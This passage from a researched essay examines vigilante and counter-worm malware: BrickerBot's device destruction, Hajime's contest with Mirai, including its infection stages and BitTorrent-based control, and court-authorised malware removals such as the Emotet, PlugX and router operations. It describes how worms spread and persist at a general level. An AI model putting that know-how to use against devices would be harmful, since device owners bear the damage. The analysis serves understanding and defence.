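BrickerBot may have contributed, but Hajime was competing with Mirai for the same kinds of devices at the time. Janit0r's account also changed. Help Net Security's *BrickerBot bricked 2 million IoT devices, its author claims* quotes him in April as saying he was "by no means claiming credit for Mirai being weak" in the first quarter. By December he was calling Akamai's figures for that quarter "concrete justification" for his work.

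### Outages at internet providers

The best-documented outage took place in April 2017 at Sierra Tel, a small provider in California. An attack reset one model of modem to its factory state, and thousands of customers lost their connections. Sierra News Online's *No Personal Data Compromised In Sierra Tel Hack* describes customers queuing at the company's offices while staff reinstalled the modems' software. Sierra Tel used up its 1,500 replacement modems and tried to order 2,000 more, but the manufacturer at first offered 100. Repairs took nearly two weeks, according to SC Media's *IoT malware turf war takes out innocent ISP provider*, and some customers also lost telephone service.

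Janit0r said that BrickerBot had been active on Sierra Tel's network, but that other malware had just infected the same modems and might have caused some of the trouble. The exact cause remains unclear. The modems worked again after staff reinstalled the software.

In July 2017, outages hit customers of two state-owned Indian providers, BSNL and MTNL. Loeb (2017) reports that Janit0r claimed responsibility, and Janit0r later wrote that he had disabled "a few hundred thousand" modems. Bose, in *Was It "BrickerBot"?*, gives about 60,000 modems for BSNL and 10,000 affected customers for MTNL. Business Insider India's *Using BSNL broadband?* (2017) gives a much lower BSNL figure of at least 2,000 modems and reports that BSNL's chairman said the malware was changing users' passwords.

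Janit0r's claim of responsibility is credible, but his count is much harder to accept. He had a reason to exaggerate the outage, although providers also have a reason to play one down. The changed passwords could have been his attempt to secure the modems or someone else's work.

### Whether destroying a device can be justified

Janit0r compared his project to chemotherapy, which no sane doctor would give to a healthy patient. He argued that insecure devices let criminals attack third parties. He had expected the huge attacks of 2016 to force the industry to act, but months later the problem remained. A destroyed camera cannot join a botnet, and if enough owners return their broken cameras, the manufacturer may start to care about security.

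He also said that destruction was "plan B", for devices he could not secure by gentler means. The command sequences that Radware recorded contain only the destructive part. He may have tried to secure the devices earlier or by another route, but there is little independent evidence of this.

The argument has some force because waiting for owners to act had not worked, but it does not easily justify destroying any particular camera. In the flood against OVH, 145,000 devices sent 1.1 terabits a second, or about 7.6 megabits a second each. OVH would not have noticed one fewer device, and a botnet's operator can replace it as long as plenty of others remain vulnerable. Destroying devices therefore does much good only if it removes a large share of the vulnerable ones, while each owner suffers the full loss immediately.

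The claim that he disabled 10 million devices also weakens his case, because if owners lost an average of $50 per device, his campaign cost them $500 million. If he disabled far fewer, he did less damage but also prevented less.

F5 objects that a consumer, business or government then has to pay to replace the device, perhaps with one that is just as insecure. F5 also points out that the attacks were illegal, but that does not answer somebody who says that breaking the law was necessary. The objection about cost is much stronger, because a chemotherapy patient agrees to the treatment and hopes to benefit from it, whereas BrickerBot made camera owners pay for other people's protection without asking them.

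Janit0r's best reply is that these owners were partly to blame. De Donno and colleagues note that some legal systems may hold people responsible for failing to protect a device that takes part in an attack. Janit0r wanted courts to make owners, providers and manufacturers liable. But an owner whose camera had an unchangeable password could have done little to protect it, and a court would at least hear the owner's side before holding them liable.

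He also did not always know what he was disabling. Some of the leaked logins for the cameras he was attacking suggested that the cameras belonged to airports and "other important facilities", where they may have been used for security.

His hope of raising awareness also fared badly. Wifatch left a message, even if few owners saw it, but De Donno and colleagues found that BrickerBot did not notify owners at all. Janit0r complained that providers blamed such outages on faulty updates or power surges, which left customers with no reason to blame the manufacturer or buy a safer device. Customers also cannot easily tell a vigilante from an ordinary criminal, since their routers are equally useless in both cases. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of routers of a US provider destroyed* describes an unrelated attack that disabled routers at the American provider Windstream and cut off internet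 access for about half of its customers within three days.

The protection also did not last. Janit0r called his work a "temporary band-aid" and pointed out that Satori, a new variant of Mirai, had grown quickly in late 2017 by exploiting a single new flaw. Researchers were still tracking Mirai's descendants in 2023 and 2025.

He also wrote that in 99% of cases, providers could have solved the problem by blocking outside access to the devices' control ports and separating customers' equipment on the network. A provider can also quarantine an infected customer's connection. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* describes a trial of quarantine and notification involving 220 customers with Mirai infections. Quarantine is inconvenient, but it stops an infected camera from attacking others, does not destroy the camera, and lets the customer find out what is wrong.

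## Hajime against Mirai, 2016 onwards

Hajime competed with BrickerBot and Mirai for the same neglected routers, cameras and video recorders. It blocked the usual ways into each device and then used the device to look for others to infect, whereas BrickerBot destroyed devices and Mirai used them to knock websites offline. Hajime's author called this securing systems, but several companies that studied Hajime doubted that claim.

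### Mirai's attacks in autumn 2016

Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016. Its copies probed random addresses for devices that accepted Telnet logins and tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62 on each. When a login worked, the copy reported it to a central server, and a separate program then installed Mirai on the device. Mirai was not strictly a worm, because its copies found new devices but did not install themselves. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, estimates that it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000.

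On 21 September Mirai flooded the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic a second, 35 times the average attack on the site. Mirai's author published the source code on 30 September, and rival operators soon ran their own versions. On 21 October one of these versions attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix or Twitter. The attacker was probably aiming at Sony's PlayStation network, which used Dyn. Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 15,194 attacks in five months, 616 of them on one Liberian telephone company.

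Mirai also stopped other malware on the devices it infected and closed the Telnet port to keep competing malware out. Like Wifatch, it disappeared when the device restarted.

### How Hajime entered a device

Sam Edwards and Ioannis Profetis, of the security firm Rapidity Networks, set up honeypots to catch a live copy of Mirai. On 5 October they caught something more sophisticated that logged in the same way. Mirai is Japanese for "future", so they named the new worm Hajime, "beginning". Edwards and Profetis (2016), in *Hajime*, describe an infection in stages:

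1. A copy of Hajime tries random addresses on port 23, the usual port for Telnet, and works through a short list of factory passwords.
2. After logging in, it reads the start of a program already on the device, which reveals the type of processor.
3. It types in a tiny program, only 484 bytes long in one version, that somebody had written by hand for that processor. This connects back to the attacking device and downloads a larger program.
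4. The larger program joins a peer-to-peer network and downloads the current settings and a scanning module.
5. The scanning module starts looking for more devices.

By April 2017, Hajime had Mirai's whole password list plus two more entries. Radware's *Hajime* reports that the worm chose which passwords to try based on the device's welcome message, which made it less likely to lock itself out with wrong guesses.

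Once installed, Hajime blocked outside connections to four ports, including the Telnet port, 23. Later Mirai variants used two of the others, 7547 and 5555, to attack home routers through the service internet providers use to manage them remotely. None of the published analyses describes Hajime removing Mirai from a device that already had it, and Mirai closed the Telnet port too. In most cases, whichever program arrived first probably kept the device until the next restart. The faster scanner therefore had the advantage, as in the race with reboots described earlier.

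Hajime deleted its own file and renamed its running program "telnetd", the name of the ordinary Telnet service. Edwards and Profetis suspected that it also imitated Mirai's login commands so that administrators would dismiss it as Mirai.

Hajime's port blocking also did some harm. Radware found that Hajime deleted firewall rules with a particular name, which providers could use to let their own staff reach a router's management port. Because Hajime also blocked that port, the deletion could shut the provider out. Deutsche Telekom had stopped a Mirai variant in late 2016 by sending its customers' routers an automatic update, so a worm that cuts a provider off from its routers may obstruct a better remedy than its own.

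### Control without a server

Hajime had no central server for the police to seize. Its author instead used BitTorrent, a public file-sharing system whose directory is a distributed hash table, which means that each participating computer stores a small part of it. Each entry has a 160-bit number, called its key. To find a file, a computer queries the participants whose own numbers are closest to the key, and they send back the addresses of computers that have the file.

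Each copy of Hajime computes the key by combining the day's date with a digest of the name of the file it is looking for and converting the result into a 160-bit number. All the copies reach the same key each day without contacting the author, and the key changes daily. They then download the file from each other.

The most important file lists the newest version of each module for each type of processor. By 2018, copies of Hajime fetched this list at midnight Universal Time and downloaded whatever had changed for their own processor. The author only had to put a new file on one device and the others would pass it on, as Igor Soumenkov of the antivirus firm Kaspersky explains in Computerworld's *Next-gen IoT botnet Hajime nearly 300K strong* (2017).

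The daily keys were not secret, since anyone who had studied the program could calculate them. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, used them to observe the network, and they also considered how somebody might shut it down:

- BitTorrent software could refuse to store Hajime's keys. But Hajime's author could then switch to the keys of other people's files, and the software would block those too.
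- Defenders could flood the directory with fake participants whose numbers lie close to Hajime's keys, so that copies find only the fakes. They would have to do this again every day.
- Internet providers could block the addresses of infected devices, but many uninfected customers share those addresses.

Herwig and colleagues conclude that no method would stop Hajime's communications without damaging BitTorrent's directory. That resilience, though an achievement for a botnet's designer, is alarming in a counter-worm because only Hajime's author had a practical way to correct or recall it.

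At first, even Hajime's author had only weak control over it. The files that Edwards and Profetis captured had space for a digital signature, but the program did not check the signature. A programming mistake also made every copy use the same encryption key, and one type of message opened a command line on the device. An outsider who worked this out could in principle have taken over infected devices or sent them a different program.

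Hajime's author evidently read the researchers' report, because later versions fixed every bug it mentioned and the author adopted the name Hajime. In *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* (2017), Symantec complains that the researchers had given the author free quality assurance. By September 2017 every copy checked a signature on each file before accepting it, according to 360 Netlab's *Is Hajime botnet dead?* (2017). This protected the devices from other intruders but removed what was probably the easiest way for anyone else to switch Hajime off.

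### How many devices Hajime held

Published estimates of Hajime's size range from under 20,000 devices to nearly 300,000, mostly because they count different things. Kaspersky published the highest figure in Securelist's *Hajime, the mysterious evolving botnet*.

| Source | Date | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Profetis | October 2016 | Devices needed to produce the attacks on their honeypots | 130,000–185,000 |
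| Radware | April 2017 | Addresses identified through honeypots, over about five weeks | Almost 19,000 |
| Symantec | April 2017 | A "modest" estimate of the network's size | Tens of thousands |
| Securelist | April 2017 | Separate hosts that asked for the settings file during the study | 297,499 |
| Herwig and colleagues | January–May 2018 | Copies active in the same 20 minutes | About 40,000, with peaks above 90,000 |

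Edwards and Profetis estimated the number of devices infected with Hajime from the attacks on their honeypots, each of which received 70 to 100 a day. Hajime scanned about 86% of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses, so if every address received as many attacks, the total was 260 to 370 billion attempts a day. They divided this total by 2 million, the most attempts they assumed one device could make in a day. Doubling that assumed rate would halve the estimate.

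Kaspersky announced itself in BitTorrent's directory under a number close to Hajime's key for the day, so nearly every copy looking for the settings file contacted it. Its researchers also searched the directory for devices offering the file and found only 15,888. A honeypot recorded attacks from 2,540 addresses in a day. Counting the copies that contacted Kaspersky was the most complete method, but it totalled hosts over a period and did not show how many were active at the same time.

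Herwig and colleagues ran the most careful study, looking up Hajime's keys every 16 minutes from 26 January to 31 May 2018. They chose that interval because the directory keeps an address for 32 minutes, so a longer gap could have missed some devices. They repeated each request until the replies contained few new addresses. They also offered Hajime's files, without delivering any, and recorded which devices requested them. They then contacted every copy of Hajime they had found and collected its public key for encrypted connections, which is a different kind of key from those in the directory.

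Encryption keys are better than internet addresses for counting devices. During ten days in March, each copy of Hajime in Brazil appeared at about 1.3 addresses, because providers there kept reassigning addresses. In South Korea, about 20 copies shared each address. Counting addresses would therefore have overstated Hajime's size in Brazil and greatly understated it in South Korea.

The study collected 10,536,174 encryption keys, but a single infected device could produce many of them. Each copy of Hajime generated a new key whenever its main program started, so a device that restarted and was reinfected counted twice. Updating the main program also changed the key. A device that restarted and was reinfected once a day would have produced 126 keys during the study, so about 84,000 such devices could account for the total.

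The number active at once is more informative, and it stayed near 40,000 until late March. The median key lasted 5.6 hours, and only 18% of keys lasted more than a day. Herwig and colleagues could not confirm the obvious explanation, frequent restarts. Home routers restart much less often in rich countries than in poorer ones, yet keys in the United States generally disappeared sooner than keys in India or Brazil.

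This turnover probably explains most of the gap between Symantec's and Kaspersky's figures. In 2018 the researchers saw about 5.4 million internet addresses in 126 days, or roughly 43,000 new ones a day. At that rate, the total seen in a network with about 35,000 addresses active at any moment would reach Kaspersky's 297,499 in about six days. Both companies could have been right, with Symantec describing the network's size at one time and Kaspersky counting every address that had appeared in it. Herwig and colleagues say their count is larger than those in earlier reports, which is true of the honeypot studies but not of Kaspersky's total.

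### Growth after new exploits

Hajime's author published no updates between 30 October 2017 and 17 March 2018. The network stayed about the same size for at least the last seven weeks of that period, because copies kept infecting devices that had restarted. None of the analyses mentions an expiry date for the worm. If the author had lost interest or lost the signing key that winter, outside observers would not have noticed a difference.

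Updates to Hajime resumed on 18 March. Six days later its author added Chimay-Red, an exploit for MikroTik routers taken from a leak of CIA hacking tools. Most copies collected the update at midnight. The number of active copies rose from an average of 42,674 in the last hour of 24 March to 71,026 in the next hour, and reached 93,467 a day later. An internet-wide survey identified fewer than 1% of Hajime's devices as MikroTik equipment before the update and 80% the day after.

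On 8 May Hajime's author added an exploit for a type of fibre-optic router, using flaws that other researchers had published ten days before. The network peaked at 95,746 active copies 31 hours later. Neither jump lasted, and on the last day of the study the average was back to about 42,000. Herwig and colleagues don't explain the decline. Owners may have patched their routers, or other malware may have taken them over after a restart.

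These jumps show how quickly a counter-worm with working updates can respond to a new flaw. But the updates could serve any other purpose just as quickly. New versions of Hajime's main program reached nearly every copy soon after midnight, so Hajime's author could have changed what tens of thousands of devices were doing within about a day.

### Judging the author's intentions

Early versions of Hajime displayed a message about every ten minutes that began "Just a white hat, securing some systems." A white hat is a hacker who breaks into systems to improve their security. Hardly any owners would have seen the message, because it appeared only on the device's internal terminal. It was digitally signed, so it almost certainly came from Hajime's author, but the signature doesn't prove that the claim was true.

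Researchers found no code in Hajime for flooding websites or attacking anyone, apart from the module that spread it. Edwards and Profetis had thought its author would probably sell attacks eventually. Herwig and colleagues still knew of no attack when they published their 2019 study.

That long silence is evidence in the author's favour. Suppose a criminal with such a network had a 10% chance of launching a visible attack in any given month. The chance of seeing none in the 20 months from October 2016 to May 2018 would be 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If a well-meaning author would never attack, the silence multiplies the odds of good intentions by about eight. The 10% is a guess, though, and would be lower for a patient criminal. The calculation also leaves out uses that outsiders might not notice, such as watching through the cameras or selling access to a few valuable networks.

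Others were more suspicious of Hajime. Soumenkov told Computerworld that he had never seen anyone build a botnet and leave it idle. "It must be up to something," he said. Dale Drew, security chief at the network company Level 3, had seen protective worms that patched a device and then erased themselves, whereas Hajime stayed. Radware's researcher asked why a white knight would keep devices "hostage", and why Hajime's author did not make the firewall rules permanent and then leave.

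According to Symantec's analysis, a restart wiped out Hajime's changes, so an author who wanted to protect these devices had to keep reinfecting them or replace their built-in software. Replacing it works differently on each model and is sometimes impossible without physical access. But permanent firewall rules might have been feasible on some models, and Hajime's author could have tried them without keeping a back door.

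The new exploits also do little to show which explanation is right. They gave the author more devices, which a criminal would want, but a protector would also have wanted to reach those routers before rival botnets, which could use the same published flaws. If the suspicious explanation was right, the exploits made Hajime much more dangerous.

Some later changes look worse. On 26 March 2018 an update for the most common type of processor let Hajime start again after a device restarted. This would have made the protection last longer, but owners could no longer remove the worm by restarting the device, which had been the simplest way. A week later the settings file carried a new message, a version of Archimedes' boast that he could move the world with a lever and a place to stand. It may have been a joke, but owners who knew that a stranger controlled their router would have had reason to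 find it less funny.

A settings file from August 2017 had a valid signature but lacked the white-hat message, and it included settings for the kind of processor used in PCs. 360 Netlab could download only two of the modules it listed, neither of them for PCs. The company thought that either the author was planning to attack PCs or somebody had stolen the signing key, and it preferred the first explanation. Hajime's settings had already listed a module for PC processors in October 2016, which makes a theft less likely but does not rule it out.

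Wifatch's developers had at least published most of their code and answered questions about it, while Hajime's author gave outsiders one sentence of explanation and marked the contact line "CLOSED". As with Wifatch, a new update or a stolen key could have changed what the program did, whatever the author first intended.

### Did Hajime reduce Mirai?

Mirai reached about 600,000 devices at the end of November 2016 and had fallen to roughly 100,000 by late February 2017. Hajime was spreading during those months and blocked the ports that Mirai used, but that doesn't prove it caused the decline.

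Antonakakis and colleagues suggest other causes. Deutsche Telekom's patch may explain the end of the November peak. To study the longer decline, they compared infections on each network on 21 September and 28 February. Telefónica Colombia lost 38,589 infected devices, or 98.5% of its total. VNPT in Vietnam lost 90%, and Claro, a Latin American provider, lost 80%. These three networks account for about 30% of the worldwide decrease, which suggests that some of their operators took action. Infections increased on a few other networks.

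Hajime scanned random addresses worldwide, so on its own it would not have cleared one network almost completely while others got worse. It is an especially poor explanation for Colombia, which had 14% of Mirai's devices in September but only 2% of the addresses that attacked Kaspersky's honeypot with Hajime the following April.

Vietnam, by contrast, had 12.5% of Mirai's devices in September and 20% of the Hajime addresses at that honeypot in April, more than any other country. One would expect this if Hajime had taken devices that Mirai would otherwise have held. But the Vietnamese devices with Hajime may have belonged to customers of other providers, and the honeypot recorded only one day's attacks. Nobody appears to have checked whether they were the same devices.

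Hajime's size also limits how much of Mirai's decline it could have caused. Mirai lost about 233,000 devices between the two dates. If Hajime held 40,000 devices at the time, as it did a year later, and Mirai would otherwise have infected all of them, Hajime would explain about 17% of the loss. It could explain the whole loss only if the 297,499 hosts Kaspersky counted had been active at the same time, which is unlikely.

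A second set of data, from the internet's root servers, allows a more direct comparison of Hajime and Mirai. Both exploited a flaw in the setting that tells a home router where to get the time. The attacker sends a command in place of a time server's name. A vulnerable router runs the command, but some other routers try to look it up as an internet name. Since the command does not end like a real name, the query goes to the root servers, the top level of the internet's directory of names, and leaves a record of the failed attack there.

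Herwig and colleagues collected a fifth of the queries that reached one of the thirteen root servers over more than 15 months. They recorded 125 million attempts and attributed 96.6% to Hajime and 3.3% to Mirai, although Mirai had started using the flaw a month earlier. Hajime clearly searched for these routers far more than Mirai did. The data cannot show how many routers Hajime protected from Mirai, because they include only failed attempts, cover a single flaw and don't record what happened to a router afterwards.

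The same figures also indicate how much unwanted traffic Hajime caused. If the other root servers received similar numbers of queries, Hajime made about 8 billion of these failed attempts, or fewer if some routers sent more than one query per attempt. The owners of those routers gained nothing, since their routers did not have the flaw.

A proper test would compare Mirai infections on similar networks with and without Hajime, or follow them when Hajime's size suddenly changed. 360 Netlab saw Hajime shrink in late July 2017, when there were no updates, and grow again in August. New exploits in 2018 nearly doubled Hajime's network within two days. No published study seems to have measured Mirai during those weeks. Hajime probably kept Mirai off some devices for hours at a time, but how many is unknown.

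Hajime did not end the Mirai problem. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* cites figures from the network company Cloudflare showing that Mirai-based traffic was the third most common type of network-layer flood in the first quarter of 2025. Hackread's *Mirai Malware Evolves into Hundreds of Variants Driving Botnet Growth* attributes much of a further rise in botnet activity during 2025 to Mirai's descendants.

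### The last traces of Hajime and its author

There is little public information about Hajime after May 2018, when Herwig and colleagues stopped measuring it. The title of a threat-database entry, OffSeq's *Hajime Linux IoT botnet's P2P nodes (activity since Jan 2020)*, indicates that somebody was still finding active copies in early 2020, and the original record dates from April of that year. Profetis, who publishes code as Psychotropos, kept an automatic list of Hajime's files but has since archived it. There seems to be no public record of whether or when the last copy disappeared.

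Nobody appears to have publicly identified Hajime's author, whereas prosecutors charged Mirai's creators within about a year of its biggest attacks. Soumenkov thought the consistent style of Hajime's code might mean that a single developer with plenty of time wrote it. Edwards and Profetis noticed that the author preferred English and created most files between 15:00 and 23:00 Universal Time, with none between midnight and 05:00. They took this as a sign that the author was in Europe, although the busy hours also match 11 a.m. to 7 p.m. in New York.

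Herwig and colleagues found two clues that point to the Netherlands. Hajime avoided three blocks of addresses for no obvious reason, and the only internet provider with addresses in all three was Dutch. The first address they saw using the time-server exploit was also in the Netherlands. They are right to present this as speculation, because anyone can rent a server there.

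## Removing malware by court order, without a worm

Police forces have also changed software on strangers' machines, usually with a court's permission and without a worm. These operations test the claim that only self-copying software can reach neglected machines, because many of the owners had missed weeks of warnings or did not know anything was wrong.

### Emotet, January to April 2021

Emotet arrived in spam email and then let its operators install other malware, such as ransomware. One infection disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost more than $1.4 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Eurojust and Europol's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists eight countries whose authorities took part in the takeover of its servers that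 January. An FBI agent, Newman (2021), in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, explained the method to a federal court:

1. Each infected computer contacted Emotet's servers about every 15 minutes.
2. Police outside the United States gained access to some of those servers and replaced the Emotet program there with a file of their own.
3. Infected computers downloaded the file as a routine update. It changed Emotet's encryption keys and replaced its list of servers with a list of police servers.
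4. From then on the computers called the police servers, which recorded their addresses and passed nothing on.

The police did not have to search for victims, because only infected computers could communicate with the servers they had taken over. *Gefangen im Netz?*, by the Frankfurt prosecutor Bertram (2022), describes the German court order as a "hybrid" that combined seizure with the use of technical means and extended to systems discovered later. The FBI sought an American warrant only as a precaution, in case a court decided that the two countries were acting jointly. Newman does not describe any test of the file.

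The file also contained an uninstaller set to run on 25 April. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), writing for the security firm Malwarebytes, thought the delay gave administrators time to look for other infections. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, said it needed to identify the affected systems to secure evidence and help users clean up. Bertram explains that the authorities gave the addresses to national computer emergency teams so internet providers could tell their customers.

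When the date came, the uninstaller deleted the Windows service and the startup entry that ran Emotet. It also tried to move the program file to a temporary folder but failed, according to the Malwarebytes analysis quoted in SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. That bug was fairly harmless because Windows no longer started the program.

The police redirected more than 50,000 systems worldwide, but had found about 1.6 million addresses with signs of infection since April 2020. In the United States, about 2,000 computers had received the file by 19 February, out of more than 45,000 that appeared to be infected. The gap probably overstates how many infected computers were missed, because home internet addresses change and some owners had already cleaned their computers. A computer switched on for an hour would have connected about four times, so most machines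 in regular use should have received the file within days, though those that stayed off did not receive it.

The file did not remove ransomware or password-stealing programs that Emotet had installed. Emotet returned in November 2021, when criminals began building a new botnet.

### Web shells on Exchange servers, April 2021

In early 2021, several groups of hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers through flaws that had no patch yet. They left web shells, small scripts that let an intruder control a server through its website. Microsoft disclosed the flaws and released patches on 2 March, and many owners removed the shells themselves. At the end of the month, hundreds of shells remained on American servers.

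The US Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) includes the FBI's warrant application to a court in Texas. The FBI had a list of the web shells left by one early group, with the exact location of each file, and the warrant covered only the shells on that list. Agents also had the passwords, although the department blacked out how they got them. They planned to open each shell, enter the password, save a copy as evidence, and send a command to delete only that file.

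The FBI first tried the command on its own server, where it deleted the shell and affected nothing else. It also briefed an outside expert on the code. The court gave agents 14 days from 9 April and let them delay telling owners for up to 30 days, because the hackers might have changed the shells if they had heard of the plan. Afterwards the FBI emailed owners whose contact details were public and asked internet providers to notify the rest.

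The operation removed shells from hundreds of servers. But *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021) warns that the FBI did not patch the flaws or look for anything else the hackers had installed. Unpatched servers therefore remained open to other intruders. Cheese had the same weakness in 2001, when it closed Li0n's back door but left the flaw that Li0n had used to get in.

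### PlugX, 2023 to 2025

PlugX is spying software, and one version of it spreads on USB drives. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that in 2023 researchers at the French security firm Sekoia took over the IP address of the malware's control server for $7. Over six months, about 2.5 million IP addresses in more than 170 countries contacted it, including 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day.

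Sekoia found that it could order PlugX to delete itself. Eye Security, which had bought a similar lapsed address, took legal advice and went ahead. But Sekoia's researchers worried about the legal problems of a worldwide clean-up, according to The Record, and proposed "sovereign disinfection", in which each government decides for its own territory. Sekoia built a website where officials could choose the networks to clean, and the Paris prosecutor's office and French police supervised the work.

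In the United States, the FBI worked with the French police, who had access to the server. When an infected computer contacted the server, the server requested its IP address. If the address was in the United States, the server sent PlugX's own self-delete command, which removed the program, its files and the registry entries that started it. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files, according to the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*.

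Each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI needed nine of them between August 2024 and 3 January 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the operation removed the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks. Internet providers told the owners afterwards, and the authorities also announced the operation publicly.

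Countries elsewhere took part to varying degrees. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of infected networks, 22 showed interest in removing the malware, and ten removed it. The campaign sent 59,475 commands to 5,539 addresses, or nearly 11 per address. Some of the repeats could come from several computers sharing an address, and others from reinfection.

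Computers could be reinfected because the self-delete command did not clean USB drives. Sekoia had a second method that did, but it required running new code on people's computers, so the campaign mostly used the simpler self-delete command. Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts* notes that neither method could eradicate the worm completely. A cleaned computer could catch PlugX again from an infected drive that was not plugged in during the cleanup.

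### Hijacked routers, April 2026

Routers are a better test of the case for counter-worms because Wifatch and Hajime entered the same kind of device. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* describes Operation Masquerade, which the FBI announced in April 2026. Russian military intelligence had stolen the logins for thousands of TP-Link routers and changed the setting that tells a router where to look up internet names. It then sent selected victims to imitations of services such as Microsoft's webmail and collected their passwords.

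With a court's permission, the FBI sent commands to compromised routers in the United States. The commands collected evidence, restored the name-lookup setting and blocked the way the Russians had got in. The government tested them on the affected models with help from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Owners could undo the changes by pressing the reset button, and the FBI worked with internet providers to notify them. The department doesn't say how many routers were cleaned, but iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* puts the number in the thousands.

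The FBI had done something similar in early 2024 with routers infected with Moobot, many of which still had their factory passwords. According to the US Department of Justice, the FBI changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management until the owners regained control. This gave the routers much the same protection as Hajime, which also blocked ports, but without leaving a program on each one that attacked other people's devices.

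The protection is no more durable, however. When the FBI cleaned routers in another network, the KV Botnet, the US Department of Justice warned that restarting a router without further steps would leave it open to reinfection. After Masquerade, owners still had to update their routers' software, or replace routers the manufacturer no longer supported.

These clean-ups also required access to the infected machines. Emotet and PlugX contacted servers that the police could control, and the Exchange hackers' web shells still accepted commands. Hajime had no server to seize, and it closed the ports usually used to break into devices. Researchers could list the addresses of infected devices, but the police would still have needed an exploit or a working password to clean them.

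These operations were also slow. The FBI removed the web shells six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws, and the American PlugX clean-up began long after Sekoia had taken over the address. That is fast enough for an infection that lasts for years, but Code Red reached most of its victims within a day. Court orders can replace a counter-worm that cleans up slowly, but not one meant to outpace a fast-spreading worm. However, the race equations show that a counter-worm also protects very few machines if it starts a few hours late.

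### The law a private counter-worm meets

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly send a program or command and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. A "protected computer" is practically any computer connected to the internet. "Damage" means "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program or a system.

The FBI told the Texas court that the mere presence of an unauthorised web shell impaired the integrity of a server. The same reasoning would cover a counter-worm's copy of itself, even if its creator argued that removing malware improves a computer's integrity. Welchia also restarted people's computers, which made them unavailable for a minute or two. The act exempts authorised police investigations, but not volunteers.

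A British prosecutor has to prove even less. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to access programs or data knowing that the access is unauthorised, even without damage or a bad motive. Section 3 adds a more serious offence for anyone who commits an unauthorised act intending to impair a computer's operation, or being reckless about whether it will. Recklessness could cover a worm author who cannot test every machine in advance.

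The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a "hack back" bill, was introduced in the US House of Representatives in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have given victims of an attack a defence against criminal charges if they entered the attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack, provided they notified the FBI first. Congress never passed the bill.

The bill would not have helped the author of a counter-worm much anyway. It excluded intrusions into "intermediary" computers, which the attacker has used but does not own. Nearly every machine that a worm infects is one of these, so the defence would not have covered even CRClean, which entered only machines that had already attacked it.

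Japan and Germany have given their own authorities new powers to stop cyberattacks, but neither country's law lets a private person release a worm. Japan's active cyber defence law, passed in May 2025, allows the police and the armed forces to enter and disable servers used in serious attacks, normally after an independent commission has approved. In Germany, a bill published by the Bundestag gives the federal police forces powers to redirect traffic and to read, delete or change data on IT systems to stop attacks. *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026) reports that the lower house approved the new powers in November 2026, and dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026) reports that the upper house also approved them.

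### Why a warrant fits a worm badly

An American judge can normally authorise searches only within the court's own district. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure makes an exception for remote searches of computers that were damaged without authorisation and are located in five or more districts. The FBI used this rule for Emotet, the web shells and PlugX.

A warrant under the rule does not have to list every machine. The Exchange warrant listed each web shell, but the PlugX warrants covered any infected computer in the United States that contacted a particular server and answered a request for its address. A warrant for a counter-worm could presumably describe its targets in the same way, as all computers in the United States infected with a named worm, but what the counter-worm does next creates difficulties.

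A counter-worm that vaccinates computers has to enter clean ones, but the rule covers only damaged ones. A "conservative" counter-worm avoids that problem by entering only infected machines, but it uses each computer it cleans to search for other infected ones. Permission to remove malware from someone's computer doesn't include permission to use that computer to break into others. The Exchange warrant expressly did not authorise agents to alter how the servers worked, and turning a server into a scanner would do that.

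Keeping a worm within national borders is harder still. The PlugX server checked each IP address before it sent the self-delete command, and an address is only a rough guide to where a computer is. Thousands of copies of a worm would each have to make that check correctly on their own, and a mistake could put a copy in a country where no court had authorised it. Of the 34 governments that asked Sekoia for records, 24 did not go on to clean any machines. Some may have been slow or short of staff, but the decision was theirs to make, and a worm that spread across borders regardless would have denied them that choice.

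The court also keeps control through deadlines and notice. The FBI had to apply again every 14 days and make a reasonable effort to tell the owners. A worm could carry an expiry date and report every machine it entered to a central server. But if its copies can do that reliably, the police already have a list of machines and a channel to each, so they have less need for the copies to spread on their own.

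### Consent, error and precedent

None of the owners agreed to these operations beforehand. A judge approved them after hearing only the government's side, and the court papers in the Exchange and PlugX cases were secret until the work was over. The FBI had a sound reason for the secrecy, since warning the owners would also have warned the hackers. But that reason does not show that the owners would have agreed, and somebody investigating a break-in might well have wanted to examine a web shell before the FBI deleted it. The FBI kept copies of the shells, which partly answers this objection.

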